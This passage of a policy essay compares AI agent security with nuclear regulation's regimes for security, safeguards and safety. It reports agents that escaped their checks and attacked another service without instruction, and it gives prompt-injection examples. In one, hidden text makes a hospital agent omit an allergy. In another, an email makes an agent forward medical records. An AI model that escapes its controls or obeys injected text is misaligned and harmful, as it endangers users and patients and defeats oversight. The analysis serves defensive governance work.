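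The disagreement is therefore about whether developers can build complete and useful checks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably turn an instruction such as "do not share sensitive data" into precise rules, because what counts as sensitive depends on the situation. Tracking data through a model is also difficult. If a model reads one untrusted email among 50 trusted files, the software has to treat its whole answer as untrusted, and soon almost everything the agent produces is marked untrusted.

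OpenAI's agents also escaped from checks of this kind before they attacked Hugging Face. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the escape to the implementation, which left a route out through the shared package service. This explanation fits the facts, and OpenAI could close that route without retraining a model. But if a frontier developer overlooked such a route, a water company with a small IT department could easily overlook one too.

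AI Now's position is convincing for agents protected mainly by training or another model, but too broad for agents whose every dangerous action has to pass a simple, fixed check. For example, a power company could let an agent read suppliers' emails and order spare parts, as long as separate software limited the orders to approved suppliers and small amounts. A hijacked agent might order the wrong part, but it couldn't control the grid.

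Fixed checks offer much less protection when people rely on what an agent tells them. Hidden text in a patient's file could make a hospital's agent leave an allergy out of its summary. CaMeL and FIDES might both allow this, because the agent would take no forbidden action. AI Now's advice covers such cases, since it also opposes letting agents that read untrusted data inform safety-critical decisions. Even if the agent's system had a high grade for enforcement, a doctor would need to check the original file.

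## How nuclear regulation divides security, safeguards and safety

Nuclear energy is a useful precedent because governments have spent decades dividing its risks among separate sets of rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organization, distinguishes three sets, all of which can apply to the same plutonium in the same building. Security protects nuclear material and plants against theft and sabotage. Safeguards detect whether a country is diverting material from peaceful uses to weapons. Safety prevents accidents and limits their effects.

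### The three regimes

The main security treaty is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980 and dealt mostly with material in international transport. A 2005 amendment, in force since 2016, extended it to material that a country uses, stores or moves at home, and to the protection of nuclear facilities against sabotage. Member countries must also make stealing nuclear material a crime and prosecute or extradite suspects.

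INFCIRC/225, a set of IAEA recommendations on physical protection, gives more detailed advice. According to DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, the recommendations aren't legally binding in themselves, but some bilateral agreements make them binding for material that one country supplies to another.

A government typically specifies a "design basis threat", which describes the attackers that a nuclear plant's operator must be able to resist. The IAEA's *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), by an expert advisory group, explains that governments have threat intelligence that operators lack. Governments must also be ready to reinforce a plant's guards during an attack. RAND's security levels similarly define protection by the attacker it should stop, but AI developers can choose which level to meet, while a nuclear operator must prepare for the attackers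 its government specifies.

Safeguards treat the authorized holder of the material as the possible wrongdoer. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153, is the model for agreements with countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Each country keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check the accounts against their own measurements. The aim is to detect promptly if a significant quantity is diverted to weapons or "for purposes unknown", so inspectors don't have to find a bomb or a plan to build one.

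The IAEA's governing board can act without proof that a country has diverted nuclear material. If the agency can't verify that no diversion has taken place, the board can report the country to the United Nations Security Council after giving it a chance to provide reassurance.

The main treaty on nuclear safety is the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), which covers civil nuclear power plants on land. It gives the licence holder prime responsibility for a plant's safety. Each country must also have a regulator that is effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. Countries report on their compliance and answer questions from other members at review meetings (IAEA, 2024). The convention provides no fines for a poor report, so enforcement depends on national regulators, which can refuse or withdraw a licence.

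| Regime | Who has the main duty | Test | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | The government sets the rules and the threat; the operator protects the site | Can the site resist the specified attackers? | National inspections and criminal law |
| Safeguards | The government, including for private companies under its control | Can inspectors account for the material? | IAEA inspections, then the IAEA board and the Security Council |
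| Safety | The licence holder, under a national regulator | Has the operator reduced the risk of accidents as far as is reasonable? | National licensing, with international peer review |

### Why two kilograms and eight kilograms are both thresholds

Security and safeguards use different thresholds for plutonium. The security convention sorts nuclear material into three categories, and Category I requires the strongest protection. The figures below are for plutonium whose radiation wouldn't make it hard for a thief to handle. The protection listed is the convention's minimum for storage during international transport.

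| Amount of plutonium | Category | Protection in storage |
|---|---|---|
| More than 15 grams, up to 500 grams | III | An area with controlled access |
| More than 500 grams, less than 2 kilograms | II | Constant surveillance, a physical barrier and few entrances |
| 2 kilograms or more | I | The same, plus vetted staff and guards in close contact with response forces |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the same limits for uranium-233, another material suitable for weapons, in *Appendix M to Part 110*.

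For safeguards, a "significant quantity" of plutonium is 8 kilograms, four times the threshold for Category I. The IAEA defines it as roughly the amount someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive from. The figure allows for material lost during processing and is not a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

The figures differ mainly because they serve different purposes. The security threshold determines how heavily to guard a particular store. It makes sense to set it well below the amount needed for a bomb, since thieves could combine 2 kilograms from each of four stores. The safeguards threshold sets a goal for what inspectors should be able to detect across a country, and their measurements are never exact.

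Inspectors divide plants into areas and draw up a balance for each one. INFCIRC/153 lists the entries, which give this formula:

*Material unaccounted for* = *starting stock* + *additions* − *removals* − *final stock*

Suppose an area starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 35. According to its records, 105 kilograms should remain. If inspectors measure 104.2, then 0.8 kilograms is unaccounted for. The cause could be theft, residue in a pipe or an imprecise scale. INFCIRC/153 therefore requires the IAEA to state the limits of accuracy along with the unaccounted amount.

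Measurement error makes small diversions hard to detect. Suppose inspectors set their alarm threshold so that random error alone would trigger it 5 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss of 8 kilograms, they would need a standard error of about 2.4 kilograms or less, and about 0.6 kilograms or less for a loss of 2 kilograms.

A large plant may not be able to manage either from its accounts alone. If it handles 1,000 kilograms between inventories with a standard error of 0.5 percent, or 5 kilograms, the alarm would detect an 8-kilogram diversion slightly less than half the time and a 2-kilogram diversion about 11 percent of the time. This calculation uses an invented error rate and assumes normally distributed errors. More frequent inventories would help, as would the seals and cameras that INFCIRC/153 prescribes to supplement the accounts.

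Nuclear material can be exempt from safeguards and still need physical security. At a country's request, the IAEA must exempt up to 1 kilogram of plutonium from safeguards. A kilogram kept in one place still falls into security Category II, which requires a barrier and constant surveillance.

Both thresholds involve judgement about acceptable risk, so neither comes directly from physics. The IAEA noted in the foreword to an earlier revision of INFCIRC/225 that several member countries wanted the table of categories reviewed.

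### When locks get in the way of firefighters

The 2010 report gives many examples of measures that serve both safety and security. A reactor's containment building keeps radioactive material from escaping after an accident and also keeps attackers out. Backup equipment keeps the plant safe when a pump fails and forces a saboteur to disable several targets instead of one.

Other safety and security measures conflict. A barrier that delays attackers can also delay the fire brigade or block an escape route. Guards might have to shoot towards equipment that keeps the reactor safe. Heavy concrete around a machine can make it harder to inspect and repair. Cutting the power for maintenance might switch off security cameras.

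Safety and security can also conflict over how much information to share. Safety usually improves when operators tell each other about accidents and near misses, while security staff share details only with people who need them. For example, a detailed safety study might identify the sequence of failures that would release the most radiation, which a terrorist could use as a plan. The report recommends protecting such studies while keeping most safety information open.

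When a conflict is unavoidable, the report recommends choosing the option that minimizes the overall risk to the public. This is sensible but can be hard to apply. Analysts can often estimate how likely a pipe is to break, but the report says the probability of a deliberate attack is difficult to estimate. Decision-makers may therefore have to weigh a safety team's probability estimate against a security team's description of a possible attack.

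In the United States, a regulation described by the NRC requires operators of power reactors to assess and manage possible harm to both safety and security before they make certain changes. A similar rule could help AI developers. For example, a developer that planned to save bandwidth by deleting a model's reasoning would first have to check whether its prompt injection monitors needed that reasoning.

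In 2017, the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) created a task force with experts from both safety and security, which produced *Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security*. The IAEA's *Regulatory Oversight of the Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2024) collects the agency's requirements and advice on the subject, along with examples of regulators' practices.

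Proposals to coordinate all three regimes often use the name "3S", for safety, security and safeguards. At their 2008 summit in Japan, the G8 countries backed a Japanese initiative to build all three into new nuclear programmes. The IAEA's *Security during the Lifetime of a Nuclear Facility* advises giving each equal consideration from the start, because requirements are more likely to conflict if designers add them later.

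These proposals coordinate the regimes without merging them. Safeguards are often handled somewhat separately, and the 2010 report leaves them out because they rarely affect safety at power plants the way security does. Safeguards seals and cameras may help detect a theft, but INFCIRC/153 doesn't specify how many guards a plant needs.

The report says many countries see advantages in having one regulator for both safety and security. Where there are two regulators, they need a formal way to consult each other. In either case, the report recommends that the operator have a single management structure at each site with ultimate responsibility for both safety and security. The nuclear precedent is therefore compatible with separate AI standards, but it suggests that if the teams applying them at a developer report to different executives, those executives should have to resolve any conflicts.

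The division was partly a result of history, which makes it a weaker example to follow. Countries might have divided the subject differently if they had designed all three parts at once. The IAEA published its first recommendations on physical protection in 1972, the same year as INFCIRC/153, but the safety convention came 22 years later. In 2010, the expert group still considered the international security regime less mature than the one for safety.

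### Matching the regimes to AI risks

Several authors have compared AI with nuclear technology, though usually for purposes other than adapting its division into security, safeguards and safety. NPSGlobal's *The Blind Spot in AI Governance* comes close to adapting it. The paper draws on nuclear non-proliferation to propose a "Dual-Risk Framework", which separates the reliability of an AI system from deliberate misuse by people. These categories roughly correspond to safety and security, but the framework has no separate category for safeguards.

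AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that putting AI in a nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. This objection applies more to copying nuclear institutions than to using the three regimes to check whether a set of AI rules has overlooked a kind of risk.

The three-part comparison below is an analysis, not an established framework.

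| Nuclear regime | Closest AI risk | Main similarity | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Theft of model weights | Both define protection by the attacker it should stop | A thief can take a copy and leave the original |
| Safeguards | Misuse by someone with authorized access | The suspect already has permission to use the technology | Inspectors would have to judge how people use a model, as well as where it is |
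| Safety | Harmful malfunction | Harm can occur without an attacker | An agent can look for ways around its own safeguards |

#### Theft without anything missing

Nuclear accounting works because plutonium can't be in two places at once. If a thief takes 8 kilograms, the store has 8 kilograms less. But a thief can steal model weights by copying them, which leaves the originals in place. If a developer has five copies of a model and a thief makes another on a hard drive, the developer will still count five, and the formula for material unaccounted for will give zero.

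A developer could instead compare the data leaving its network with the answers that customers should have received, but this has the same weakness as measuring plutonium in a large plant. If a service sends out 2.4 terabytes a day and its accounting is accurate to 0.1 percent, about 2.4 gigabytes a day could leave unnoticed, which would add up to a terabyte of weights in about 14 months. The comparison also wouldn't detect weights carried out on a disk.

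Grading nuclear material by quantity doesn't transfer well to model weights. Sixteen kilograms of plutonium is two significant quantities, and a country that has it can make more bombs than one with eight. A second copy of a model's weights gives a thief almost nothing, because the thief can already duplicate the first. Part of a copy may be useless or nearly as good as the whole, depending on which part it is and how well the thief can repair it. A table of categories for weights would therefore have to grade models by what they can do, which is harder to measure than mass and which a developer may not know until after training.

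Stolen model weights are also harder to recover than stolen nuclear material. Governments can search for stolen plutonium and return it to a guarded store, but police who seize a stolen copy of a model can't tell whether other copies exist. Under INFCIRC/153, safeguards on nuclear material end once the IAEA determines that it has been consumed, diluted beyond use or lost beyond practical recovery. Running a model doesn't use it up, so stolen weights may remain a risk until newer models make them obsolete.

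In both fields, the main threats depend on the type of site. According to the 2010 report, theft is a minor concern at most nuclear power plants, where the main danger is sabotage that releases radiation. The exceptions are plants that use fresh fuel containing plutonium. Security at a site that stores weapons-usable material may need to focus on theft rather than sabotage. AI sites differ in a similar way, since only some hold model weights.

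#### Who the authorized holder is

Safeguards correspond to two situations in AI. One is a customer with a valid account, who is authorized to use a model but never holds the weights. The other is the developer, who holds the weights and can also misuse the model internally.

An AI developer both supplies its customers and inspects them, and has to judge what they are using the model for. A nuclear inspector mainly has to establish that declared material is still where it should be, because plutonium in a sealed store can't also be in a bomb. A model can serve a bank and a fraudster at the same time, so knowing where it is does not show that customers are using it properly.

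Safeguards are a closer match for internal deployment, since an outside body would check an organization that controls the technology. INFCIRC/153 offers some practical ideas for such checks:

- Inspectors may require only the minimum information they need.
- They must protect commercial secrets.
- A country can ask them to examine especially sensitive designs on its own premises, so that the documents never leave.
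- It can also have a special accounting area drawn around a commercially sensitive process.

AI companies have good reason to want similar protection when outsiders examine their systems. METR's investigation at OpenAI worked partly this way, but OpenAI let the investigators in voluntarily. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA has a right to inspect, and a country that repeatedly rejects proposed inspectors may have to answer to the agency's board.

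INFCIRC/153 also requires a country to tell the IAEA without delay if an unusual incident suggests a loss of nuclear material above an agreed limit, or if containment has unexpectedly changed so that someone could remove material without permission. The second condition applies even if nothing is missing. A comparable rule for AI would have applied on 26 May 2026, when OpenAI's agents reached the internet, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A report might not have prevented the attack, but someone outside OpenAI would have known about the weakness.

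A rule like this would be hard to apply internationally. INFCIRC/153 is for countries without nuclear weapons. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States have voluntary agreements, under which the IAEA drew conclusions only about selected facilities. The strictest nuclear inspections therefore don't apply in China and the United States, where AI inspections would matter most because many of the leading AI developers are based there.

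#### Accidents that behave like attacks

Nuclear safety deals with unintended events such as earthquakes, broken pipes and human mistakes, while security deals with people who deliberately try to get around protective measures. The distinction works because the reactor itself cannot act deliberately.

OpenAI's agents looked for a way out, although nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. By the IAEA's definitions, their behaviour resembles an attack even though its cause resembles an accident. A safety team that only calculated the rate of random errors would underestimate the risk, because an agent that fails once may try something else. The team would need to test the barriers as if a hostile person were inside.

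An ordinary malfunction is easier to classify. If an agent misreads an invoice and pays $1,000 instead of $100, its developer can measure how often this happens and add a limit on payments. The nuclear comparison fits this case well, including the idea of defence in depth, in which a second layer of protection compensates if the first fails.

#### Where prompt injection belongs

Prompt injection has features of all three categories. Suppose a stranger's email makes an agent forward its user's medical records. This is a security problem because the stranger acted maliciously. It also resembles misuse of authorized access, because the agent used permissions its user gave it. And it looks like a malfunction, because the model did something that neither its developer nor its user wanted. If the agent works inside an AI developer and can reach the machines that hold the weights, the same email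 could also be the first step in stealing them.

The case would probably count as a security matter under the IAEA's definitions, because they depend on whether someone intended harm. This classification determines who leads the investigation but not who has to fix the problem, since different teams may be responsible for the model and for the agent's permissions.

A shared fix may still be possible because, according to the 2010 report, making a plant more robust against human error also protects it against malicious insiders, and vice versa. Similarly, a rule that an agent can send medical records only to the patient's doctor would stop both a hijacked agent and a confused one from sending them elsewhere. The company could adopt the rule without deciding which category the risk belongs to.

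Nuclear law's way of assigning responsibility is harder to apply to AI. A nuclear plant's licence holder has prime responsibility for its safety, and a regulator can refuse to let the plant operate. Several parties share responsibility for an AI email agent, and none needs a licence to run it. The theft of customer records through Drift involved a compromised integration, not stolen weights or a malfunctioning model. None of the three nuclear regimes has a close equivalent for that kind of theft, so AI rules modelled on them would need separate provisions for compromised integrations.
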